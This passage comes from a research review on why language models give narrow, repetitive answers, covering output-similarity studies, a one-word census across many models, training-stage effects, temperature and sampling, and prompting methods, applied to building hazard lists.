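Neither set of answers fits the description of two clusters. The 50 most similar answers came from eight of the 25 models. If all the models gave interchangeable answers, a random draw of 50 would include about 22 models; if their answers were completely separate, the 50 most similar would all come from one. Eight is closer to the result for separate answers, but the overlap is hard to interpret because nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently but answer the same question.

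Across the twelve topics, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81. Schaeffer and colleagues don't report the average for two answers from different models, but it is about 0.65 when calculated from the spreads they give. A second model therefore seems to add some variety, though part of the difference may be in format, such as menus, rather than ideas.

The finding that single models repeat themselves holds up better. The figure of 0.81 matches the original almost exactly and comes mostly from newer models, so there is no sign that later models fixed the problem. The dominance of the river also holds up under a method that uses no embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published evidence doesn't establish that a hivemind exists, though they don't claim to have settled the question. They also reject the original paper's conclusion that the problem has to be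 fixed in training, partly because rewording the prompt raised the measured variety.

The largest gap is the lack of human answers to compare with the models' answers. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors, and Heraclitus used the image some 2,500 years ago. The models would be repeating a human habit if 80% of people also chose a river, but replacing a varied set of images with one if only 20% did. Jiang and colleagues' data fit either case. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from paid online workers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

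A study of hazards would need human answers for the same reason, to separate narrowness from agreement that is simply correct.

### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people and compared how much the answers varied within each population. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on models' legal judgments, reports that Wenger and Kenett found the models' answers substantially more similar to one another than the people's were, even after controlling for differences in how the answers were structured.

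That control matters because a shared format can make responses look similar even when their ideas differ, which is the main objection to the hivemind figures. The control may not remove all the effects of a common style. Still, this study compares models with people, which Jiang and colleagues did not do, and its results support the view that models produce a narrower range of ideas. It also covers many models, whereas most of the experiments with human users gave everyone the same one or two, so the convergence they found could have been specific to ChatGPT.

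The unrelated-words test that Doshi and Hauser gave their writers is a standard one. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, GPT-4 scored higher on it than people did on average. Its successor, GPT-4-turbo, did worse and used the word "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists. The score depends only on the distances between words within one list, so a model could score well by giving the same good list every time.

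Different models also give similar answers in brainstorming tasks, though there are no human answers for comparison. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tests prompts designed to steer models away from obvious solutions, reports that individual ideas became more novel, but different models' solutions remained similar and strongly favoured digital technology. A model with the same bias would list software faults as hospital hazards more readily than a night shift with too few nurses. This is a guess, but a team could quickly check its own list for the bias.

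### A census of one-word answers

One-word answers avoid disputes about embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name, in one word, a member of a category such as trees, tools or philosophers. Most models answered each of the 96 prompts eight times, and there were 78,348 usable answers in total. The models range from GPT-3.5 to ones released in September 2026.

Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

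The one-word limit does not seem to have caused this. When Parikh removed the limit and took the first answer from each free reply, 95% were still oak. People's names were an exception. Picasso was the most common answer when models had to name a painter in one word, but most free replies gave Vincent van Gogh first. The models also do not simply pick the most common word, since the top answer was the one that occurs most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories.

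Models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the alternative. Among condiment answers other than ketchup, 91% were mustard, and among inventor answers other than Edison, 95% were Tesla. Using several less predictable models may therefore add only one more answer to a pool.

To compare models with people, Parikh took each person's first answer from published surveys that asked people to list members of a category. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that the surveys shared with the census. The top answer had an average share of 69% among models and 36% among people. Some of that gap could be because each model answered several times, so Parikh also gave every model a single vote on the 14 categories with complete human data. In that comparison, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

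The comparison is rough because the human answers came from American undergraduates in about 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could, while the models had to give one. The shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical member. People were more predictable than the models when asked for a country. Of the people, 66% named the United States, presumably because they lived there, while the models divided their answers among Japan, France, Canada and others.

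Oranges were the first fruit that came to mind for 14% of the students, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". Besides repeating the most popular human answer more often than the students did, the models almost entirely left out a very ordinary one that they certainly know. If the same holds for hazards, a model's list could lack an entry that one analyst in seven would mention first, so a team should not assume that only unusual hazards go missing. This is an inference, since naming a fruit requires no analysis, and a hazard prompt gives the model more to work with by describing a particular system.

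### Differences between models and over time

Parikh ranked the models by how surprising each one's answers were, given the answers of all the others. The surprisal of an answer is −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers (with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave), so each additional bit means the answer is half as common. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30 bits.

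High surprisal is not always desirable. Phi-4 correctly named some unusual minerals and flowers, but it also gave "barometer" as a kind of weather. For a hazard list, someone would have to separate the unusual but valid entries from the mistaken ones.

Newer models do not reliably give more varied answers. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more predictable from one release to the next, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation models moved away from the common answers. Parikh found no clear trend across the six main model families when comparing only models of similar size. Consistent with this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found that, in longer responses, each model repeated itself more between 2024 and 2026, but different models did not become more alike. A team that repeatedly questions one model may therefore get less variety than it would have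 two years ago, but the benefit of adding a second model has not necessarily shrunk.

### Why the tail matters

A pool in which two ideas each make up half the answers has an effective number of 2. The hospital pool, with shares of 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%, has an effective number of 2.03. The two pools score almost the same but need different remedies.

In the pool with two equally likely ideas, a team will find only two hazards however many times it asks. To find more, it needs another source, such as a different model, a published list or people who know the hospital, unless the developer changes the model. The other pool already contains rarer hazards, which the team can find by asking repeatedly. A hazard with a 5% share has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50 independent answers. The team can discard repeats of the dominant hazard, wrong facts in the letter. It could also tell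 the model to exclude that hazard, which would shift the probability towards the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the models had only two metaphors for time, getting a third would require changing the models, but because there is a long tail of rare answers, an easier method could draw out others. A long tail in answers pooled from many models doesn't guarantee that each model has one. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each does, and 27 of the 105 models in the census never gave an answer that no other model gave. A team that uses one very predictable model may therefore have almost no rare answers to draw on.

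Sampling also cannot prove that the tail of rare ideas has ended. A hazard with a probability of one in ten thousand will probably not appear in a few hundred answers, and the team cannot distinguish it from one the model would never produce. The difference matters little in practice, because sampling is a poor way to find either.

The effective number of ideas is not very sensitive to such rare entries. If ten hazards with 1% each replace the two with 5% each, the pool grows from four hazards to twelve, but the effective number rises only from 2.0 to 2.4. Someone reading the raw answers would notice little change, since nine in ten would still name one of the same two hazards. But coverage triples if all twelve hazards are relevant and the team samples long enough to see each at least once.

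## How training narrows a model's answers, and what temperature can restore

Developers build a language model in two main stages. They first train it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model continues text and often fails to answer questions. In post-training, developers tune it towards answers that people or graders prefer, which produces the assistant that most people use. Either stage can make answers more repetitive, and so can training data that several developers share. Temperature and other sampling settings act later, when the software draws tokens from the finished model's probabilities.

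### Common patterns in the training text

Some ideas appear far more often than others in training text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that next-token prediction favours these dominant patterns at the expense of rare ones. If most articles about hospital software discuss the risk of leaked records, a model trained on them will tend to mention that risk too.

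Word frequencies in the training text probably don't fully explain the repetition, because a model that had learned them perfectly would repeat a common idea only as often as writers do. Parikh calculated what would happen if a program chose the census's one-word answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in text. The models' favourite answers would have had an average share of 12%, but their actual share was 63%. General word frequency is a rough guide, though, because the relevant frequency is how often writers mention a particular tree or tool when they need an example.

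Base models already lean towards the same favourites. For each category, Parikh took the models' six or so most popular answers and checked which one a base model ranked first. Its first choice was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, depending on the base model, compared with 17% by chance.

### How preference training changes the probabilities

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example questions and answers. The model then goes through preference training, in which it learns from judgments about which answers are better. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems.

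In preference training, developers want high-scoring answers but don't want the model to drift too far from its starting point. They therefore maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The distribution that does this best is

p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a complete answer to a given prompt, and p_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, which is the model this stage starts from. r(y) is the answer's score, β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and p\*(y) is the answer's new probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values must be divided by their total to add up to 1.

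If two answers get the same score, the ratio of their probabilities does not change. If one scores higher, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in score. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so small differences in score can become large differences in probability. If graders mark down answers that describe ways to misuse a system, the formula implies that such answers will become rarer, even when a safety team asks for them. The studies below did not test this inference.

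### A preference for the familiar

The formula alone doesn't explain why a model would favour one of several equally good answers more strongly after training than before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency of graders to prefer familiar text. They cite psychological research in which people like and trust text more when it is familiar and easy to process. They write the score as

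r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

where r_true(y) is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The second term uses the reference model's own probability as a stand-in for familiarity. (A further noise term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and cancels out.)

Putting this score into the formula turns exp(r(y)/β) into exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log p_ref(y)). The last factor equals p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the p_ref(y) already in the formula gives

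p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. The factor containing r_true is the same for all equally useful answers, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power term.

Suppose three equally useful answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each by 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If each answer is a separate idea, the effective number of ideas falls from 2.8 to 2.3.

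Rare ideas lose far more probability. In the library example, 200 rare ideas shared a probability of one in five, so each had one chance in a thousand. After squaring, the probability of game nights rises from 50% to 83%, and the combined probability of the 200 rare ideas falls to about one in 1,500. All remain possible, but a library that asks a hundred times will probably see none of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another.

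This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more typical. The estimates also don't give a value for γ, because β varies between training runs and because Zhang and colleagues measured likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

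The account may fit hazards well, although the test did not include any. A grader comparing two sensible hazards for the hospital assistant may have little reason to prefer either, and in that situation graders choose the more familiar one.

### Where the variety goes

If typicality bias in preference data were the main cause, most of the loss of variety would occur during preference training. Researchers can check this with open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage.

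In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a small open model, on 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, maths, code and questions about contested values. They drew 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The versions followed three training routes from one base model. Think was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

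| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the example answers each was trained on. Two models wrote all of Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, whose answers had already narrowed, and restored some of the lost variety. Both models also ended with about the same amount of variety.

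Between the base model and Think, answers to story prompts became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80 on one measure) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20 on another). A hazard list could change in the same way, with every entry phrased differently but few distinct dangers among them.

Part of the loss in variety came from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part from narrowing among right answers on six tasks with checkable answers. That narrowing accounted for about 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test and 57% to 64% on maths, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems. On a hazard list, only narrowing among the relevant entries would reduce coverage.

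Other studies divide the blame differently:

- Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3, another open model, to continue poems. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Even in their own test, then, about 70% of the loss came before the stage that typicality bias is supposed to explain.
- Parikh found that the largest step towards other models' favourite answers came at fine-tuning. In the largest Olmo model, the favourites' share of answers rose from 23% to 54% at that stage and only to 57% by the end. Part of the first step is that base models are bad at answering at all.
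- *The Alignment Tax* (2026) names preference training as the main cause. In a family of models based on Mistral-7B, the share of questions on which all ten answers fell into one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. But the average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at fine-tuning and about 0.6 again at preference training, so this measure gives no reason to single out either.
- *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a fall at every stage for OLMo 2, an earlier Olmo model.

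Fine-tuning seems to cause the largest loss of variety in most of these models, but each stage's share of the loss depends on the training data and the measure. Typicality bias may explain part of the loss after fine-tuning. It could also explain some of the loss during fine-tuning if the people or models that wrote and selected the example answers preferred familiar ones, although the HelpSteer test did not measure this.

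The studies also differ on whether written-out reasoning narrows answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without it, accuracy dropped and diversity did not recover on nearly every task, though it rose slightly for stories. Parikh compared 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 of them gave more conventional one-word answers with it on. The two tests measured different things, because a model's answers can become less like other models' answers without becoming more varied. A team that wants unusual hazards can easily try turning reasoning off, but this could also make the entries less accurate.

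### Did fine-tuning create the favourites or reveal them?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, accept that answers are already alike after fine-tuning but argue that the preferences come from the base model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics or images they later tested. This training was enough to give the model a favourite image for four of five topics.

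They then tried to create favourites by adding a single metaphor per topic. When they added the metaphor that the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers. The sixth most common metaphor appeared in only 1% to 12%. Food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, never became favourites, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

Fortier and colleagues also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. When they gave the Llama model a bare opening to complete, it compared time to a wide range of things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening, 87% of its answers compared time to a river, which made it about as repetitive as a model trained as an assistant.

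*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from tasks in which models had to produce random output. After fine-tuning, different prompts gave nearly the same distribution, which the base model could already produce with the right prompt. Preference training then made the most likely outputs in that distribution even more likely.

Other evidence suggests that tuning can give a model new favourites. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how 15 base models and their tuned versions picked a whole number. Unlike the base models, the tuned models avoided round numbers, and their favourite numbers could not be predicted from their base models. Training on five to seven copies of the same food metaphor also taught it to the model, which limits Fortier and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning can't introduce new favourites. Commercial fine-tuning sets are far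 larger and might well contain that much repetition.

Even if the favourites come from the base model, later training can determine how strongly they dominate. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census share a base. The earlier one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, and the later one did so in only 7. A developer can therefore get a much more varied model without training a new base model, although in this case some of the added variety came from unusual answers that disappeared when the software always chose the most likely token.

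### Data that developers share

Training on similar text could explain why models from different companies have similar favourites, but developers also train on one another's output. The two models that wrote Think's training examples came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Instruct's included answers from three OpenAI models. A model trained on another model's narrow answers will inherit some of the narrowness, along with the particular favourites.

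Parikh traced one such favourite, "serendipity", through the training of the largest Olmo model. The base model never gave it in 199 answers to a request for any word. After fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, though later training stages reduced it to 2%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. However, in the examples that teach the model to use software tools, an invented random-word generator returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those examples caused the habit.

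Base models may also have learned assistants' habits from the web. Qwen3's base model needed less prompting than the others to settle on a favourite metaphor, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its original training text may have contained more assistant-style writing. If so, the effects of the base model and of post-training are harder to separate than either side assumes. Models that share data can still differ, though, since the tuned models in the number experiment had different favourites.

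If different companies' models share training data, their agreement would be weaker confirmation than it looks to a team collecting hazards from several of them. The models could all have learned the same omission from the same few teacher models.

### Training for variety

Developers who want more varied answers can change the training examples or what training rewards. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking examples from many different models instead of one or two. They expect this to slow the loss of variety, but not necessarily to raise its final level, since the two Olmo routes ended close together. Fortier and colleagues are also doubtful, because single examples that did not match their model's existing preferences had no effect on it.

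Changing the reward follows more directly from the formula. If typicality bias adds α log p_ref(y) to the score, a developer could subtract the same amount, which would bring the power back to 1. The developer would have to estimate α accurately, and overcorrecting would reward answers for being atypical.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model on pairs of answer sets. The preferred set contains answers with the same meaning in different words, and the rejected set contains near-copies. The meaning stays the same because the purpose is to detect when a model is making things up. This training would give a hazard team more ways to say "wrong dose" but no new hazards. Using preferred sets that contain different ideas would be closer to what the team needs.

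*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes precision, which is high when a model's answers are good, from recall, which is high when the model can produce the full range of good answers. Recall is close to coverage. The paper finds that three existing training objectives, the quantities that training minimises, favour precision, and it modifies them to favour recall.

None of the RL-Zero models were rewarded for variety, but the amount they kept differed with the reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while models rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%. Rewards that accept many kinds of answer seem to preserve more variety. However, RL-Zero models got only 50% to 61% of school maths problems right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think, so some of the variety they preserved was in their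 wrong answers.

### What temperature does

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but some services let them set its temperature. Before each token, the model computes a number zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these into probabilities at temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01 at temperature 1 have about 0.57, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.06 at temperature 2. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and at 0.5 the first token has a probability of about 0.96.

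Typicality bias has the same effect as a low temperature because both raise probabilities to a power. For answers one token long, a temperature of 2 would exactly undo a power of 2, turning probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 back into 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. It does not exactly undo the power for longer answers, because the software flattens each token's distribution separately and only a few tokens decide what the idea is.

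Suppose the first token of an answer determines which of four hazards the answer describes, with the same probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The next 40 tokens then describe that hazard. At each of these 40 steps, the only suitable token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%.

| Temperature | Answers about the most common hazard | Answers with no unsuitable token |
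|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 0.04% |

The temperature has to rise a long way to make the rarer hazards much more common, and the text becomes incoherent before then. Each unsuitable token is extremely unlikely, but there are thousands of them, and a higher temperature makes them all more likely. One bad token can also spoil the rest of the answer, because the model continues from what it has already written. In real text, several tokens are usually suitable at each step. This makes the text less fragile, but much of the added randomness then changes only the wording, so a team may get the same hazard phrased in more ways.

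Most software limits this damage by discarding unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and drops the rest. In the example, the first two hazards add up to 0.95, so at temperature 1 the software would drop the other two at the first token, and a team would never see them however many times it asked. If the software first applied temperature 2, it would keep the third hazard but still drop the fourth.

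A top-p setting of 0.9 is common in research, including Jiang and colleagues' work on the hivemind and the replies to it, so truncation could have caused some of the repetition that these studies found. It is probably not the main cause, because in the number experiment, top-p sampling at temperature 1 moved the models' choices only slightly further from an even spread. Still, anyone searching for rare hazards has reason to turn top-p off or set it close to 1 where the service allows.

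### Tests of temperature

Researchers adjusted sampling to make machine-written text less repetitive before today's assistants existed. Sourati and colleagues trace nucleus sampling and related methods to work in 2018 and 2019 on tasks such as dialogue and translation. They also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models trained on synthetic text lost diversity, and simple changes in temperature did not restore it.

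The newer paper *Improving Diversity in Language Models* supports this, finding that raising the temperature often lowers recall. Recall counts only the variety that a reader would accept as plausible, so it can fall even as the output becomes more random. As the table above suggests, a higher temperature can shift probability to nonsense faster than to rare good answers. It could similarly make a hazard list more varied but reduce its coverage.

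Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Higher temperatures made the poems more diverse but lowered their quality. At comparable quality, their prompting method, which asks the model for several answers with probabilities, produced more diversity than ordinary prompts, and adjusting the temperature as well helped further. A team that can edit its prompt would therefore do better to use temperature alongside this method than in place of it.

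Many users can't rely on the temperature setting. When Parikh requested temperature 0, which should make a model give nearly the same answer every time, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. Parikh did not test settings above 1, but a service that ignores a request for 0 may well ignore those too. Where the setting worked, it made a large difference to the most varied models. WizardLM-2, for example, went from one of the least conventional models in the census to the most conventional at temperature 0. Teams that use such a model should at least avoid lowering the temperature, which people often do to get reliable answers.

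### Min-p and the case for retraining

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. It discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a top token with probability 0.80 sets the cut-off at 0.08, so few alternatives remain. If the top token's probability is only 0.05, the cut-off drops to 0.005 and many more remain. Min-p therefore allows more choice when no token is clearly the most likely. At a fixed temperature, it can only remove options, so any gain in variety has to come from raising the temperature beyond what would otherwise be usable.

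Jiang and colleagues found that most answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 with min-p sampling, so they called for changes in training.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods or about prompts. They add that Jiang and colleagues did not show that any change in training works better. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity; if it does not, its failure was to be expected. Min-p's developers had supported it with two studies in which people rated its output. An earlier reanalysis led by Schaeffer found that the report of the first study omitted a third of the scores, and that neither study showed an advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The reply therefore relies partly on Schaeffer's own earlier criticism, although the scores came from min-p's developers.

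The logical objection holds regardless of min-p's merits. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that rewording prompts increased measured variety also contradicts the strongest form of the claim. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so their experiment does not show that a team would find more hazards by rewording its prompts.

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, but their experiments support a narrower claim. The only such change they tested in depth was removing written-out reasoning, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which itself reduces variety. Fortier and colleagues doubt that any fix applied after post-training will be enough, but in their experiments, the prompt had a large effect. The same base model gave either varied metaphors or mostly river metaphors depending on a four-word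 greeting, and it shifted towards images such as mist and seeds when the examples in its prompt came from nature.

The most direct evidence against the claim comes from the poem experiment. After preference training, Zhang and colleagues' prompting method preserved about 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for an ordinary prompt, so much of the variety was still in the model. Diversity remained well below the base model's even with that method, so better training could add variety that no prompt in that test did.

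The formula suggests why a new prompt can produce rare ideas that more sampling would miss. Raising probabilities to a power makes rare answers rarer but not impossible. Each of the library's 200 rare ideas ends up with about one chance in 300,000, which is far too low for repeated sampling or a modest rise in temperature to recover them. If the library instead asks what would attract teenagers who dislike games, the model draws from a different distribution, in which a formerly rare idea may be common.

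## Rewording the prompt, assigning personas and combining models

Users who can't retrain a model can still reword the request, ask for many answers at once, describe a person for the model to imitate, or put the same question to models from several developers. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on metaphors, product ideas and unusual uses for objects. In the experiments below, models were not asked for hazards, so the implications for hazard lists are inferences.

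### Six ways to ask for a metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues started from a plain prompt, "Write a metaphor about", followed by one of their twelve topics. Before collecting any answers, they wrote five alternatives:

- adding the word "creative"
- asking for an original, memorable metaphor without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
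- telling the model to consider what most language models would write, then take a different approach

Fifteen models answered each version 50 times per topic. One measure was effective rank, the estimate of how many directions the answers' vectors spread in. To calculate it, a program finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction accounts for a share of the total variation.

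Putting these shares into the formula for the effective number of ideas gives the effective rank. This is 1 for a pool that varies along only one direction and 100 for a pool that varies equally along a hundred directions.

Compared with the plain prompt, the poet prompt raised the average effective rank of all fifteen models' pooled answers from 43.7 to 120.2. Within single models, the average rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The poet answers were about 26% shorter than the plain ones, so extra length can't explain the rise. The other four rewordings also raised effective rank, but by less.

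However, answers can vary in many directions and still contain few ideas. A hundred answers that compare time to a river can differ in many small ways, and each difference can add a direction. Among the twelve topics, time was the second most varied by effective rank, but it had the second fewest ideas when Claude Fable 5 labeled the answers to the plain prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had Claude Fable 5 also label answers to two of the rewordings. The effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the plain prompt, 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 when models had to avoid the usual metaphor. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the most common idea's share of all answers fell from 39% to 18% with the poet prompt and 20% with the other rewording.

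These counts leave out rare ideas, which a hazard team would care about most. The labeling covered 100 answers at a time, and an idea counted only if at least 10 of them expressed it. With the rewordings, the share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to about 40%. The additional answers could be new ideas that each appeared once, or just muddled metaphors. The experiment did not assess quality and can't distinguish the two. If rewording had the same effect on hazard lists, someone would have to read the unusual entries to find out whether any described real hazards.

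### Prompts against fixation

Design researchers call the pull of familiar solutions "fixation". *IDEAFix* tested 25 prompts on five models with 81 design tasks, such as designing an irrigation system or finding a way to promote diversity at a university. Two prompts were plain controls. Nineteen took the model through established creativity methods, such as brainstorming or Design Thinking, which begins with users' needs. The other four were written specifically for language models and pushed them away from the ideas they would normally give first. One of these asked for as many diverse and creative solutions as possible, then told the model to go outside conventional categories.

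The researchers scored an idea's novelty by its distance from the nearest idea from the control prompts. The best of the four model-specific prompts scored 0.525 and one of the controls scored 0.468, each with about 24 ideas. A prompt based on TRIZ, an engineering problem-solving method, scored 0.542 but gave only about 9 ideas. A hazard list with 9 unusual entries could easily cover less than one with 24 entries that include some ordinary ones.

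Shorter lists also tend to get higher scores on the study's diversity measure, which is the average distance between each idea and the closest other idea in the same list. An idea listed with 8 others is less likely to have a near-copy than one listed with 23. The gain from the model-specific prompt, from 0.433 to 0.460, is easier to trust because the list stayed about the same length.

The elaborate methods did no better overall than short instructions to be unconventional. The researchers suspect that words such as "wild" produced most of the effect. They also added adjectives to the tasks, and found that surprising ones made individual ideas more novel but the lists less diverse. Similarly, a team that asks only for bizarre failures might get unusual entries that are all of one kind.

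Some of the tasks involved sensitive subjects such as fraud, and the researchers removed refusals before scoring. When a team uses a model to list possible routes to misuse, a refusal would leave a gap in the list, so the team should record which questions the model declined to answer.

### Many answers in one reply

Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might assign 0.35 to the first joke and 0.25 to the second, and the user then picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. A hazard team would have no reason to pick one and could keep the whole list.

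The method can produce rarer ideas because a list that gives the favourite five times would be a strange list, so once the model has written its favourite, another idea becomes likelier. (The stated probabilities are part of the model's answer. They needn't match those the software uses to draw tokens.)

Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, measuring the share of possible answers covered on a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3% respectively. Adding probabilities to the plain request lowered GPT-4o's coverage to 87.2% and raised the Llama model's to 93.8%. The benefit that Zhang and colleagues found over ordinary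 prompts could therefore come mostly from asking for a list.

This test is better evidence about omissions than the metaphor experiments are, though simple questions have far clearer answers than "What could go wrong?" Raising the limit from 100 answers to 1,000 increased GPT-4o's coverage only from 92.8% to 94.1%.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked for ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. As the number of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they kept covering more of the range of possible products and almost matched the coverage of human ideas. But AI ideas were rare in some areas that people had explored.

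### Working in steps

A user can also split the task. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) confirmed that GPT-4's ideas were less diverse than those of human groups with an ordinary prompt, then compared several prompting strategies. Terwiesch and his colleagues highlight chain-of-thought prompting, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as breaking the task into smaller, structured steps. A model that writes out each hazard in full from the start has no step at which it compares the entries, so a hospital team could first ask for short hazard titles, have the model replace any that overlap, and only then ask for full descriptions.

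Terwiesch and colleagues found this kind of prompting effective for their student products. Together with personas, added design constraints and pooling across developers, it could bring diversity almost to the human level. That is a better result than the poet prompt achieved on ideas, but product ideas and metaphors are different tasks, and the Wharton team measured diversity by distance in meaning rather than by counting ideas.

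Showing a model its earlier answers is another way to avoid repeats, and it happens automatically when a user keeps asking in one conversation. But the model can also imitate those answers, as happened with the nature metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' prompts. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that models become fixated within a session, as people do, and that a persona could make this worse by limiting the session to one point of view. It also predicts that step-by-step prompting will help.

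A team can guard against both problems by starting some conversations fresh and, in others, giving the model the existing list and telling it to avoid the list's categories as well as its entries. If the list contains twelve software faults and the model is told only not to repeat them, it can comply by adding a thirteenth software fault.

### Personas designed to differ

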